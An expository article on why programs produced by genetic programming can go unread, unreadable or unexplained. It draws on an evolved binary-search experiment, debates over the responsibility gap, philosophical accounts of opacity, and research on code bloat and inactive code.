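# Opacity of evolved code: when programmers no longer read the software they deploy

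## How a program is evolved, and what the programmer writes

Genetic programming produces computer programs by search. A person writes a scoring rule for a task and chooses a small set of instructions that the programs may use. A computer then generates candidate programs, runs them, scores them and makes new candidates out of the better ones, until one is good enough to keep. This *evolved program* runs where a programmer's own code would otherwise go. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes uses in industrial process control, financial trading, medicine and image analysis. In some newer systems a language model proposes the changes to the code, but the rest of the process is much the same.

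Evolved code is opaque to the extent that people run it without understanding it. Code is *unread* if no person has looked at it, *unreadable* if a competent programmer could not follow it in reasonable time, and *unexplained* if a reader can follow every step but still cannot say why the program as a whole works. A program can have any one of these properties without the others, and which ones apply depends a good deal on how the program was produced.

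Alan Turing mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, and several researchers evolved small programs over the following decades. In *Genetic Programming*, McDermott and O'Reilly (2012) credit the founding of the modern field to John Koza, whose 1992 book set out the method's standard form.

### The loop

Standard genetic programming stores each program as a tree. In the tree for x + 3·y, the plus sign is the root, with x on one branch and the product 3·y on the other. Instructions that take inputs sit at the forks, and variables and constants sit at the tips. Each fork or tip is a node, and the number of nodes is the usual measure of a program's size.

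Trees suit the method because a computer can replace any branch with another of the same kind and still have a program that runs. Most random edits to ordinary source text would produce code that does not compile. Koza and Poli point out in *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* that every program in a run, from the first random ones to the final result, is valid and executable.

A run goes as follows:

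1. **Random programs.** The computer builds a starting population by picking instructions at random, up to some limit on size. Nearly all of these programs are useless.
2. **Scoring.** It runs every program on a set of inputs, the *fitness cases*, and compares what comes out with what the person wanted. The *fitness function* turns the comparison into a number.
3. **Selection.** It picks parents, with better scores improving a program's chances. In the most common scheme, the tournament, it draws a handful of programs at random and takes the best of them. A mediocre program can still become a parent if it meets a weak handful.
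4. **Crossover and mutation.** For crossover, the computer copies one parent, cuts a randomly chosen branch out of the copy, and fills the hole with a branch copied from a second parent. For mutation, it fills the hole with a new random branch. It also carries some programs over unchanged.
5. **Stopping.** The new programs replace the old ones, and the cycle returns to scoring. It ends when some program reaches a target score or when the run hits a limit on the number of rounds, called generations. The computer hands back the best program it has found.

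In their textbook, Poli and colleagues give a small example in which the target is the formula x² + x + 1 and the population is only four programs. Two of the randomly generated starting programs are 1 + x·x and x + 1. Crossover replaces one x in the first with the whole of the second, producing 1 + x·(x + 1), which equals the target. Poli and colleagues warn that real runs are far messier.

### What a person writes

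Koza and Poli list five things the user must supply, after which everything is automatic. Two make up the instruction set: the program's inputs and constants, and the operations that combine them. The others are the fitness function, the settings of the run (such as population size), and a rule for when to stop and what to return.

A real experiment makes it easier to see how much thought goes into those choices. *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too* (Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues, 2011) describes evolving programs for one of the first tasks computer science students meet. Given a list of numbers (an array) and one number from it (the key), the program must return the key's position.

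Finding a key in an unsorted array requires checking the entries one after another, so the time grows in proportion to the array's length. If the array is sorted, *binary search* is much faster. It checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the length, so 5,000 entries need about 13 checks. The researchers set both the linear and the logarithmic search as tasks.

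They did not leave the whole program to evolution. They wrote the outer shell themselves, in Java. A Python equivalent is:

```
def search(array, KEY):
    n = len(array)
    M0, M1 = 0, n - 1
    INDEX = 0
    for ITER in range(limit):
        ...            # the evolved program goes here
    return INDEX
```

Evolution had to fill in only the body of the loop. The researchers set the loop's limit to n, the length of the array, for the linear task, and to log₂ n, rounded up, for the logarithmic task, which rules out looking at every entry of a long array. The shell guarantees that every candidate finishes, because the evolved code cannot change the counter or start its own loop. The researchers left out an early exit to make the problem harder, because a program that finds the key on the second pass must then keep the answer until the last pass.

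The instruction set had 18 members.

| Instruction | What it does |
|---|---|
| `INDEX` | The current position, and at the end the answer |
| `array[INDEX]` | The number at that position, or 0 if the position lies outside the array |
| `KEY`, `ITER` | The number to find; the count of passes so far |
| `M0`, `M1` | Two spare variables, which start at the first and last positions |
| `MID` (short here for (M0+M1)/2) | The average of M0 and M1 at that moment, rounded down |
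| `TRUE`, `FALSE`, `NOP` | Two constants, and an instruction that does nothing |
| `INDEX:=`, `M0:=`, `M1:=` | Store a value in a variable |
| `>`, `<`, `=` | Compare two numbers |
| `PROGN2`, `If` | Do one thing and then another; choose between two things |

`MID` plainly comes from someone who already knows binary search, and the researchers admit as much.

### The score

For each search, the error is the distance between the position that the program returned and the correct one. A *hit* is a search with no error, and *calls* is the total number of searches. The fitness function is then:

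fitness = average error × (1 − 0.5 × hits / calls)

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. A program with 300 hits in 1,000 calls has its average error reduced by 15%. The researchers added this reduction because they thought a program with more exact answers could be better even if its average error was somewhat larger.

A four-entry array, with positions 0 to 3, shows how this fitness measure distinguishes between bad programs. Suppose the computer searches for each entry in turn. A program that does nothing always returns position 0. Its errors are 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5, with one hit in four, so its fitness is 1.5 × 0.875, or about 1.31. A program that only sets `INDEX` to `MID` always returns position 1. Its errors are 1, 0, 1 and 2, an average of 1, also with one hit, so its fitness is 0.875. Neither program looks at the key, and a rule that counted only exact hits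 would score them equally. Under this measure, the second has the lower, and therefore better, fitness, so it is more likely to become a parent, and its offspring will often contain the instruction that computes a midpoint.

The researchers also had to choose the fitness cases carefully. For the logarithmic task, the computer generated one sorted array of every length from 2 to 100 and searched for every entry in each, which comes to 5,049 searches per program. It made new arrays every generation because the researchers found that this encouraged programs that worked in general. When they tried shorter arrays, the resulting programs did not work on longer ones. They also drew the entries from a range that did not overlap with the positions. Otherwise, a program might have scored well by returning the key itself in an array where, for example, the number 7 was at position 7.

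The remaining settings were fairly ordinary. The population was 250 programs, and each tournament drew seven. Crossover produced 85% of new programs, mutation produced 5%, and the other 10% were copies. A run ended when a program scored zero or after 5,000 generations. The trees had a maximum depth, but the score did not penalise length, so it did not discourage *bloat*, the growth of programs without a matching gain in score. The researchers chose this partly because they wanted programs of any size to analyse afterwards.

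### What came out

The linear task proved easy. Of 50 runs, 46 produced a program with a perfect score, and all 46 programs also made no mistakes on *held-out tests*, which were new arrays of up to 500 entries that had played no part in selecting the program. In three of the runs, a perfect program was already present in the random starting population, before any selection, so the success was evidently due mostly to the choice of instructions.

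One of the linear programs has just eight nodes. If the entry at `INDEX` is not the key, the program sets `INDEX` to `ITER`, which moves it along the array one place per pass. If the entry is the key, the program stores `MID` in `M1`. This second action is *inactive code*, meaning that deleting it would not change the positions the program returns.

The logarithmic task was harder. In 35 of the 50 runs, the evolved program made no errors on arrays of up to 5,000 entries, fifty times longer than the longest used during evolution. These programs had between 42 and 244 nodes, and the successful runs took between 29 minutes and six days. Seven other runs produced programs that failed on a single key, usually the first or last in the array, and were right 99.96% of the time. The remaining eight runs did worse.

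Evolution may have found binary search because people had supplied much of it, including a midpoint instruction, two variables already set to the ends of the array, and a loop of the right length. To test whether the midpoint instruction was necessary, the researchers removed `MID` and let each program evolve a small arithmetic subroutine from `M0`, `M1`, the constants 0, 1 and 2, and the four basic operations. They also had to lengthen the training arrays to between 200 and 300 entries, since shorter ones tended to produce programs that did not generalise. Perfect programs appeared in 12 of 50 runs. In every perfect program the subroutine computed a midpoint, sometimes by a slightly different formula. In *Evolving Efficient List Search Algorithms*, an earlier report of the same work, Wolfson and Sipper found that all the perfect programs from this second setup were variations on binary search.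 So the midpoint instruction helped a lot, but evolution could do without it. The loop and the two variables stayed in place throughout, so the experiment does not show how the search would have fared without them.

### Fifty nodes cut to fourteen

To find out how one of the 35 successful programs worked, the researchers simplified it by hand from 50 nodes to 14. The article prints only the short version; the evolved originals went into an online supplement. In the notation used above, the short version is:

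```
INDEX = MID
if KEY > array[INDEX]:
    M0 = MID
    INDEX = M1
else:
    M1 = MID
```

The program is short enough for a programmer to recognise it as binary search. `M0` and `M1` mark the ends of the stretch that may still contain the key. Each pass checks the middle of the stretch and moves one end there.

One line is odd, though, because the usual binary search doesn't need to set `INDEX` to `M1`. The line's purpose becomes clear in a search for 61 in the sorted array 12, 19, 25, 40, 58, 61, 77, 90, where the correct answer is position 5 and the loop makes three passes.

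| Pass | Position examined | Entry there | Is 61 larger? | M0 and M1 afterwards | INDEX afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 40 | yes | 3 and 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 61 | no | 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 58 | yes | 4 and 5 | 5 |

On the second pass the program lands on the right entry, but it has no way to stop, so on the third pass it moves to position 4. The odd line then brings `INDEX` back to 5 just before the loop ends. Without that line the program would return 4. The problem arises whenever the stretch has shrunk to two neighbouring positions, because their average, rounded down, is always the lower one, and the program needs some other way to reach the upper. Wolfson and colleagues explain the line this way, and they found that many of their evolved programs handled the case similarly.

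Getting this far took manual work, even though the program was small and textbooks already gave the best solution to its problem. The same researchers later built software to help with the remaining programs, some of which were nearly five times as large.

### Printable, and possibly unread

None of this reading was necessary to obtain the program. Scoring uses only a program's outputs. Crossover and mutation cut and join branches without regard to what the branches do. McDermott and O'Reilly explain that the system treats a program as data when making new programs from it and as code when running it. The stopping rule checks a number. Koza and Poli note that people usually don't intervene during a run, except perhaps to end it. Successful logarithmic runs in the array-search experiment averaged about 1,050 generations, or some 260,000 candidate programs, and nobody could have read more than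 a small fraction of them.

The winning program can still be read, because the computer stores it as a tree of named instructions and can write it out as text at any time. Poli and colleagues call this an "obvious (but easy to forget) advantage" of the method, and they urge practitioners to routinely print the whole evolved program when they present results. The method itself doesn't include this step, so someone who only wanted a working search routine could have pasted any of the 35 successful programs into the Java shell, compiled it and used it without reading it.

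## The claim that programmers cannot know or check evolved code

Someone who used one of those search routines without reading it could have chosen to read it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the stronger claim that people who evolve software cannot know exactly what its code is or check it for errors, and that it is therefore unjust to hold them responsible for what it does. John Danaher, a lecturer at the University of Galway, calls the paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", but The Irish Times (2023) reported in an interview with Matthias that researchers now debate it widely.

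### From coder to creator

Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between courses of action. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes how the machine will behave. If something goes wrong, the operator is responsible if the machine behaved as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it didn't.

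Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody had enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it did. One of his examples is a lift system that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the system had changed its own settings since installation.

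Matthias describes a sequence of techniques that give the programmer less and less control, with genetic programming near the end. With hand-written code, the programmer states every instruction, can explain how the whole program works, and can find and fix any error. An expert system draws conclusions from a stored set of rules, but the computer searches for a way to apply them, so the programmer may not know how a run will unfold. Matthias doesn't consider this a big problem, because people can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large table of numerical weights instead of readable rules, and people can find out what it has learned only by feeding in test patterns and observing the output.

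Genetic programming brings "an additional layer of obscurity". The designer of a neural network at least chooses its architecture, and the user of a simpler genetic algorithm, such as one that evolves a list of left and right turns through a maze, chooses the symbols and what they mean. Genetic programming produces a whole program, so Matthias thinks that the programmer loses "even this minimal amount of control" and becomes a creator of "software organisms" whose "exact coding" she does not know and cannot check for errors.

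Matthias does not number the steps, but for an evolved program the argument comes to this:

1. The programmer did not write the code.
2. So she does not know it.
3. So she cannot check it.
4. So she does not control what it does.
5. So nobody can justly hold her responsible for the harm it causes.

### Testing the steps

The programmer did not write the evolved code, but she wrote much of what surrounds it. In the array-search experiment, people wrote the loop, the scoring rule and the instruction set. The user of genetic programming has to choose the symbols and their meanings before a run can start, so Matthias is wrong to say that the technique takes this choice away.

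Programmers can know a program they didn't write, since they learn other people's code by reading it. An evolved program consists of explicit symbols, as an expert system does, and Matthias worried little about expert systems for that reason. A reader can also see what a program lacks, and Matthias thinks people's inability to see what a neural network lacks is the more important limitation. The short version of the evolved binary search, for example, has no instruction for reporting that the key is absent, so anyone who reads it can tell that it will return some position even when the key is missing.

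Matthias's view has some support here. Somebody usually had a reason for adding a rule about motor faults to an expert system, and a reader can try to work out what it was. Each instruction in an evolved program also has a clear meaning, but nobody arranged the instructions for a reason. Wolfson and colleagues still worked out how their 50-node program did its job, though the attempt might fail with a bigger one. That depends on the program, however, while Matthias's conclusion is about evolved software in general.

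The weakest step in the argument is from not knowing the code to not being able to check it. Someone who knows nothing about the search routine's code can check its answer by comparing the key with the array entry at the position it returned. In the blog post *Should Software Evolve?*, John Regehr, a computer scientist whose group looks for bugs in compilers, uses this kind of check to decide what people may reasonably evolve. He is happy with evolved "black box software whose correctness can be externally verified", such as the valve timings of a car engine, but objects to evolving logic that people will have to understand and maintain.

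Matthias partly answers this by pointing out that a statistic such as "97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against the next error. That is correct, but checking need not be statistical. The program around the search routine could test every answer before acting on it, and for some programs a formal proof can cover all inputs, even if nobody understands the code. Matthias's argument is stronger where answers cannot be checked easily, as in another of his examples, a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. A patient there has no easy way to discover that a diagnosis is wrong, and the developers can offer only error rates.

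As for control, a person can limit what a program does without knowing how it does it. The evolved search code cannot run forever or delete a file, because its loop has a fixed length and none of the 18 instructions accesses files. It can return a wrong position, and how much that matters depends on what people have connected it to. Matthias's best examples of lost control, including the lift, are machines that continue to learn after delivery. The evolved search code stays the same once the evolutionary search ends and somebody takes the result, so whatever people learn about it remains true.

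People still wrote the fitness function and decided to deploy the program, so they may be responsible for what it does. Matthias partly concedes this in footnotes, where he says that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning, and that society as a whole sometimes accepts a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. But he regards responsibility for selling a system as separate from responsibility for a particular error, and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell.

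### Who answers for the harm

Most published replies concern this last step. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a book on AI, ethics and law, denies that autonomous systems necessarily create a gap. It distinguishes between causing a harm, being a proper target for blame or punishment, and having the duties of a role. Only blame and punishment are in question, because developers plainly have duties. The chapter argues that unpredictability makes those duties heavier, because a developer who cannot tell what a system will decide has to think harder beforehand about what could go wrong.

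The chapter also warns against mistaking shared responsibility for an absence of responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, the doors were open, the cargo was unstable and the captain had no warning lights. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out each person's share. An evolved program may well have a similar history, with one person choosing the instructions, another choosing the fitness cases and a third signing off the tests.

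Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and finds an "abundance" of responsible people. Kiener argues that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if she was not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to shrug off the death, and the parents are entitled to an account of what happened. Kiener applies the same condition to the engineers, testers, compliance officers and users behind a self-driving vehicle. Their account need not be technical, and it may be enough to describe the care they took and acknowledge their part. A programmer could therefore answer for evolved code she cannot explain.

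A third reply, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that there are gaps and argues that some of them are welcome.

The best answer to Kiener is that a person can be answerable for something without deserving blame for it. Matthias counts people as responsible either because they should be able to explain themselves when asked, or because others may rightly resent or praise them. Kiener restores the first kind of responsibility but leaves the second open, since his lorry driver can avert blame by showing that he took care. It seems right that there may be nobody to blame if a program injures somebody even though everyone who evolved, tested and deployed it took proper care. But this is equally true of a hand-written program with a subtle bug that careful reviewers missed, so evolution does not create the gap.

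Whether people took proper care depends on what they could have found out. A developer who deployed a 14-node program without taking the few minutes needed to read it has little excuse for not knowing what was in it. A developer who studied a program for weeks and could not follow it has a better excuse, though she still chose to deploy it. Matthias's phrase about not knowing the "exact coding" applies to both developers.

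### Unread, unreadable, unexplained

"Unread" describes whether people have read the code, not how clear it is. Hajo Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers on AI use "opacity" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of the people dealing with it. Being unread is part of the people's situation. The eight-node linear search would be unread if someone installed it without looking at the code, and would remain so until somebody spent about a minute reading it.

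Code can be more or less unreadable to a competent programmer, depending on the text, her tools, and how much time she can reasonably spend on it.

A reader can follow the steps of *unexplained* code without learning why they work. For example, tracing the evolved binary search through three passes in its search for 61, as in the previous section, does not establish that the same program would find 19, or that it would work on an array of 5,000 entries.

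An explanation of why this program works has to cover every search, and the following one does. At the end of each pass, `INDEX` equals `M1`, whichever branch the program takes. Each comparison rules out half of the positions where the key might still be, or as near to half as whole numbers allow, and `M1` is always the highest position left. With eight entries, the possible positions go from eight to four, then two, then one. The last remaining position is `M1`, so `INDEX` is correct. This argument applies when the entries are sorted and all different, and the key is among them. The loop runs log₂ n times, rounded up, because that many passes are just enough to get from n positions to one.

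In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, an interview recorded in 2016, the computer designer Danny Hillis recalls evolving some programs that sorted numbers much more efficiently than anything he could write. He "could see all the lines of code" but could not explain why that sequence of instructions should sort numbers perfectly. The sorting networks that Hillis (1990) described evolving in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* illustrate how this could happen. Every step in a sorting network compares the numbers in two fixed places and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Each step is easy to follow, but it is much harder to see why a particular list of steps sorts everything.

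Hillis suspects that some evolved programs have no explanation of the kind people want, which he describes as a story about causes and effects. He compares them with the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its few hundred neurons and their connections but still cannot really say how the system works. His suspicion goes well beyond the evidence from the sorting programs, which shows only that one expert could not explain them. Someone else, or Hillis with more time, might have managed it.

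### Accounts of opacity in philosophy

Philosophers of science have worked on a similar problem in computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", and essentially opaque if her nature prevents her from ever knowing them. By these definitions, the process of running unread code is opaque to everyone, but not essentially opaque if someone could read the code and follow what it does. A program too long for any human to read might be essentially opaque.

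Hillis's sorting programs are harder to classify. He could see every line, so whether they were opaque to him depends on which elements are relevant and what it takes to know one. In *Opacity thought through* (2021), Claus Beisbart objects that Humphreys leaves both points unclear. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. That definition fits Hillis's case well, because he did not understand why the programs produced their results.

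Beisbart also considers a narrower proposal by the philosophers Durán and Formanek, that a computation is opaque if nobody can check its correctness by hand. Their definition applies to a run of a program, and a run can be opaque even when the code is easy to understand. The eight-node linear search, for example, would loop a billion times on an array of a billion entries. Nobody could check every pass through the loop, but anyone who understands the eight nodes knows why the answer will be right.

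Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries it out. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened on a particular run, with particular data on a particular machine. Reading the code gives no run transparency. For example, it doesn't reveal that cosmic rays have corrupted the data of a telescope hanging from a balloon.

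Creel names genetic programming as a method whose products may lack functional transparency. The algorithms it produces are often long and unintuitive, and people may know an algorithm's class without knowing the algorithm itself. This is close to what *unexplained* means here. Unreadable code lacks structural transparency. Unexplained code also lacks it to some extent, because Creel requires the reader to understand how the code brings about its result, which takes more than being able to read the code or trace one path from an input to an output. Creel's scheme has no separate category for unread code, since it covers only opacity that troubles skilled people who are already trying to understand a system.

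Creel also points out that hand-written programs can lack functional transparency. Climate models accumulate what programmers call kludges, local fixes that make the model run but have no basis in its theory. After enough of them, even competent programmers who wrote the whole program may no longer know exactly which algorithm it carries out. So evolving a program is only one way of producing unexplained code.

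### Some harder cases

The three conditions separate several kinds of software that people tend to call black boxes.

| Code | Has anyone read it? | Could a competent programmer follow it? | Can anyone say why it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis's sorting programs | Yes | Yes, line by line | Hillis could not |
| Machine code from a compiler | Rarely | Slowly, in small pieces | Yes, by way of the source |
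| A closed-source library | Yes, its makers | Usually | Usually its makers |
| The weights of a large neural network | No | No | Only in part |
| A huge old system whose authors have left | Yes, at one time | In parts | Perhaps not any more |

A closed-source library looks just like unread code to the customer who installs it, but its makers have read it, and she can ask them questions or complain. Creel excludes this kind of concealment from the discussion of opacity. It does seem to be a different problem, and the likely remedies are contracts and disclosure rules.

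Creel notes that a person with the weights and input of a small neural network could trace every neuron's response and predict the output. She still might not know why the network classified an image correctly or how much each neuron contributed, so the network would be unexplained. A large network is also unreadable. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) describes this in terms of time: neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output as it happens. Creel objects to such formulations because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow live, yet people can examine it afterwards. The number of steps is a bigger obstacle than their speed. A reader can also understand a comparison such as `KEY > array[INDEX]` by itself, but can usually learn almost nothing from a single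 weight.

The old system is the most interesting comparison because people wrote every line of it for a reason. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the knowledge programmers build up, which he called their theory of the program. Someone with this theory can say how each part of the program relates to the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how best to change it when needs change. Naur thought no text could fully convey this theory.

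In one of Naur's cases, a team set out to extend another team's compiler. The newcomers had the annotated program and lengthy design notes, but several of their proposals ignored existing facilities discussed in the notes and would have patched over them. The original team noticed the problem at once. Some ten years later, after other programmers had taken over, the old structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

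Naur calls a program dead once the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. By this definition an evolved program is dead from the start, because nobody ever held a theory of it, and there is nobody to ask about its code. Naur says that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible", then more cautiously that it is costly and may produce a different theory from the original. Wolfson and colleagues did something similar, without documentation, when they made sense of their evolved program. This is weak evidence against the strict version of Naur's claim, because they already knew binary search and so had most of the theory.

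### Nobody reads machine code either

An obvious objection to worrying about unread evolved code is that for decades programmers have been running code they never read. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into processor instructions, and hardly anybody looks at those instructions. If this is acceptable, it is not clear why evolved code should be any worse.

Unlike with evolved code, people who don't read machine code can rely on its source, which a person wrote and others can read, and on the rule that the compiler must preserve the source's meaning. The source and the language definition together determine what the machine code should do, including on inputs nobody has tried. If it does something else, the compiler has a bug.

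For an evolved program they have only a score, and many different programs can achieve the same one. Suppose that the target is x² + x + 1, as in the textbook example, and that the fitness cases are x = 0, 1 and 2. The right outputs are 1, 3 and 7. Now consider this program:

x² + x + 1 + x·(x − 1)·(x − 2)

The added part is zero in all three cases, so the program gets a perfect score. At x = 3 it returns 19, but the right answer is 13. More fitness cases would reveal the error, but for any finite list of cases, someone could write another program that is right on the whole list and wrong elsewhere. Such programs have to get longer as the list grows, which makes a search less likely to find one, though it still could.

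The same difference affects how people find faults. If two compilers translate the same source into programs that behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong, provided the language defines what the source means. In the comments under his post, Regehr suggests using a second compiler this way, to supply the correct answers for tests of the first. However, two evolved programs with perfect scores can give different outputs for a new input without any fault in the search that produced them. The fault is then in the fitness function, or in somebody's decision that a perfect score was good enough.

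Compilers do have bugs, and Creel describes how hidden layers of software can mislead the people who build on them. A ready-made function for integration may accept a programmer's data and return a number without performing the calculation she intended. Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software only when they compared the results of two packages. Trust in such code comes largely from wide use and from comparisons like that one. Many people run a popular compiler and report what goes wrong, whereas an evolved program may have a single user.

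Evolved programs also go through compilers. The array-search programs ran in Java, so they relied on the same kind of unread machine code as any other Java program. But they lacked a source that a person had written and understood. The same is partly true of source code that a language model writes and nobody reads.

A person writes the fitness function to express what she wants, so it could be compared to source code, with evolution as the compiler. The comparison would be fair if the function stated the correct behaviour for every possible input and somebody could establish, by proof or by trying all the inputs, that the program conforms. Regehr agrees that exhaustive testing would make it fine to evolve repairs to a program, but doubts that this helps much in practice. He calls evolving a fix to the logic of a compiler perhaps "the dumbest idea on record", because any serious repair is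 closely tied to the rest of the code.

Regehr does not object, however, to evolving the order in which a compiler runs its stages. A bad order makes the compiled programs slower but doesn't break them. Every order the search can produce should preserve the meaning of the source, so nobody needs to understand why the winning order is faster.

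## Why evolved programs are hard to read

In a well-known test for neural networks, about 200 points lie on two intertwined spirals, and the network must use each point's x and y coordinates to classify it by spiral. Koza (1992), in *A Genetic Approach to the Truck Backer Upper Problem*, applied genetic programming to the same task. Starting from 10,000 random formulas, the search produced one that classified every point correctly.

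The formula has about 180 nodes, with sines, arithmetic and conditions nested inside one another. One piece, which occurs four times, is `(% (SIN X) (+ -0.12499994 -0.15999997))`, in a notation that puts each operation before its inputs. The percent sign stands for division, so this is the sine of x divided by the sum of two constants. A person would have written the sum as −0.285. In two other places the formula divides y by itself, which always gives 1, even when y is zero, because Koza defined division by zero to give 1. Its first test compares y + y with x + y, a roundabout way of comparing y with x.

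Koza could follow the formula's method only by tracing it back through its ancestors. Yet a person who knows a point's direction and distance from the centre can separate the spirals in one line, because on each spiral the direction changes steadily with the distance. None of the operations in the evolved formula gives a direction or a distance directly, so its awkwardness may be partly due to the instruction set. The score also didn't reward short formulas.

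### Code that does nothing

Many evolved programs are long because they contain inactive code. Some of this code never runs, as in this fragment, which uses the variables of the array-search experiment:

```
if KEY > KEY:
    M0 = MID
INDEX = ITER
```

A number cannot be larger than itself, so the computer never reaches the middle line. To find such code, a programmer can record which instructions run on the fitness cases. An instruction missing from the record may still matter, because it may handle inputs that the fitness cases don't include. In this example, the programmer can rule this out by reading the condition.

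Other inactive code runs but does not affect the output. In the formula x + 0·(3·y), the computer calculates 3·y and then multiplies it by zero. A record of executed instructions would not show that this code is inactive. The programmer can replace the suspect branch and see whether any output changes, or record the value at every node and look for values that never vary, such as the product 0·(3·y), which is always zero.

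These checks only show whether code is active on the inputs tested. In the faulty program from the previous section, x² + x + 1 + x·(x − 1)·(x − 2), the last term looks inactive on the three fitness cases but changes the answer for other inputs.

Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, avoided this uncertainty by choosing a task with only 64 possible inputs and testing programs on all of them. Each program received six binary digits. Two of them formed a number that picked out one of the other four, and the program had to return that digit. In one run, all 500 programs in the population had a perfect score by generation 312. Langdon let evolution continue, and the program trees grew until one reached the limit of a million nodes in generation 5,355. Over the run, an average of only 497 nodes per tree had any effect on the output.

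Most of these working nodes lay near the root of the tree, and they barely changed between generations 400 and 500. The large branches around them had no effect on the program's output. For example, if one input to an AND operation is always 0, the operation always returns 0, whatever the branch supplying the other input contains. In still longer runs, some trees grew past 100 million nodes. To understand such a program, a reader would first have to find the few hundred nodes that affected its output.

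### Why programs grow

Not all growth in program size is bloat, since a small random program may need more instructions to handle all the fitness cases. But Langdon's trees kept growing for thousands of generations after their fitness could no longer improve. Researchers have studied the cause of bloat since the early 1990s, and Poli and colleagues wrote in 2008 that no single theory was generally accepted.

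Crossover cannot be the whole cause. Averaged over many crossings, the standard kind takes out branches as large as those it puts in. The average size of programs therefore changes only if selection favours some sizes over others. Poli and colleagues express this as an equation:

expected mean size in the next generation = Σ ℓ × p(ℓ)

Here ℓ is a program size, p(ℓ) is the probability that selection picks a parent of that size, and the sum covers all sizes in the population. If half the programs have 10 nodes and half have 30, the mean is 20. If selection picks a 30-node parent 60% of the time, the expected mean in the next generation is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30, or 22. A theory of bloat has to explain why selection would pick larger programs more often when their extra code doesn't improve their scores.

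One explanation is that inactive code protects a program's offspring. Crossover cuts at random, and a cut through working code usually does harm. If a program has 50 working nodes out of 100, half of the cuts hit working code, compared with only 5% if it has 50 out of 1,000. The longer program is no better at the task, but more of its offspring will be as good as it is, and they will be picked as parents more often than damaged ones.

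Langdon's measurements fit this account. In the 500 generations after the whole population first reached a perfect score, about 498 of every 500 offspring differed from their parent only inside branches whose output never varied. On average, about two of those 498 had a worse score, as did 0.8 of the two offspring with changes elsewhere. Offspring with changes outside the protected branches were therefore about a hundred times more likely to have a worse score.

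Stevenson (2023), in *The Struggle for Existence*, tested the explanation by removing the protection. His programs controlled simulated animals that foraged on a grid, and each program was a string of one-letter instructions, such as X for reproduce and M for move. There was no crossover, but a newborn's program sometimes received one random mutation. Under one group of settings, every successful animal died within its first turn. In the run that Stevenson describes, a turn lasted two instructions, so any instructions after the second never ran.

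The two-letter program XM took over at first. After 20,000 generations, longer programs that began with the same two letters displaced it, although they behaved identically. Almost any mutation to XM is harmful, while a mutation to a program of 27 instructions, the maximum, usually changes code that never runs. When Stevenson gave every instruction its own separate chance of mutating, extra length no longer protected the first two instructions, and the longer programs lost their advantage.

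This is good evidence that protection can cause bloat by itself, though it comes from a simple system without crossover. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (Langdon, Soule and colleagues, 1999) tested the protection theory in various experiments and found it incomplete. Sean Luke went further in *Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (2000), where "introns" means inactive code.

Inactive code may also spread because it sits next to useful code. When crossover copies a good branch into another program, it also copies any inactive code in that branch. Walter Tackett called this *hitchhiking*. As Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) recount in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Tackett found that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat when selection ignored the score. Hitchhiking predicts this, but the size equation predicts no average growth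 without selection whatever the mechanism, so the finding doesn't favor hitchhiking over other explanations.

A third possibility is that long programs outnumber short ones at any given score. Consider programs made from the operations + and × and the symbols x, 0 and 1. There are 18 such programs with three nodes, and two of them compute x + 1. There are 216 with five nodes, and 22 of those compute x + 1, including (x + 0) + 1 and 1 × (1 + x). The proportion is about a tenth in both cases, but there are eleven times as many five-node solutions. In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli argue that once improvements become rare, a search mostly finds new versions of programs it already has, and most of the available versions are long.

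Poli and colleagues describe mathematical results that support the premise. For several kinds of program, including trees without side effects, the proportion that compute a given function settles to a fixed value as programs get longer. Langdon and Poli's argument also applies to any search with variable-length solutions, with or without crossover. Stevenson's second experiment is weak evidence against the argument as a full explanation, because long programs gained no advantage in that experiment even though just as many were possible.

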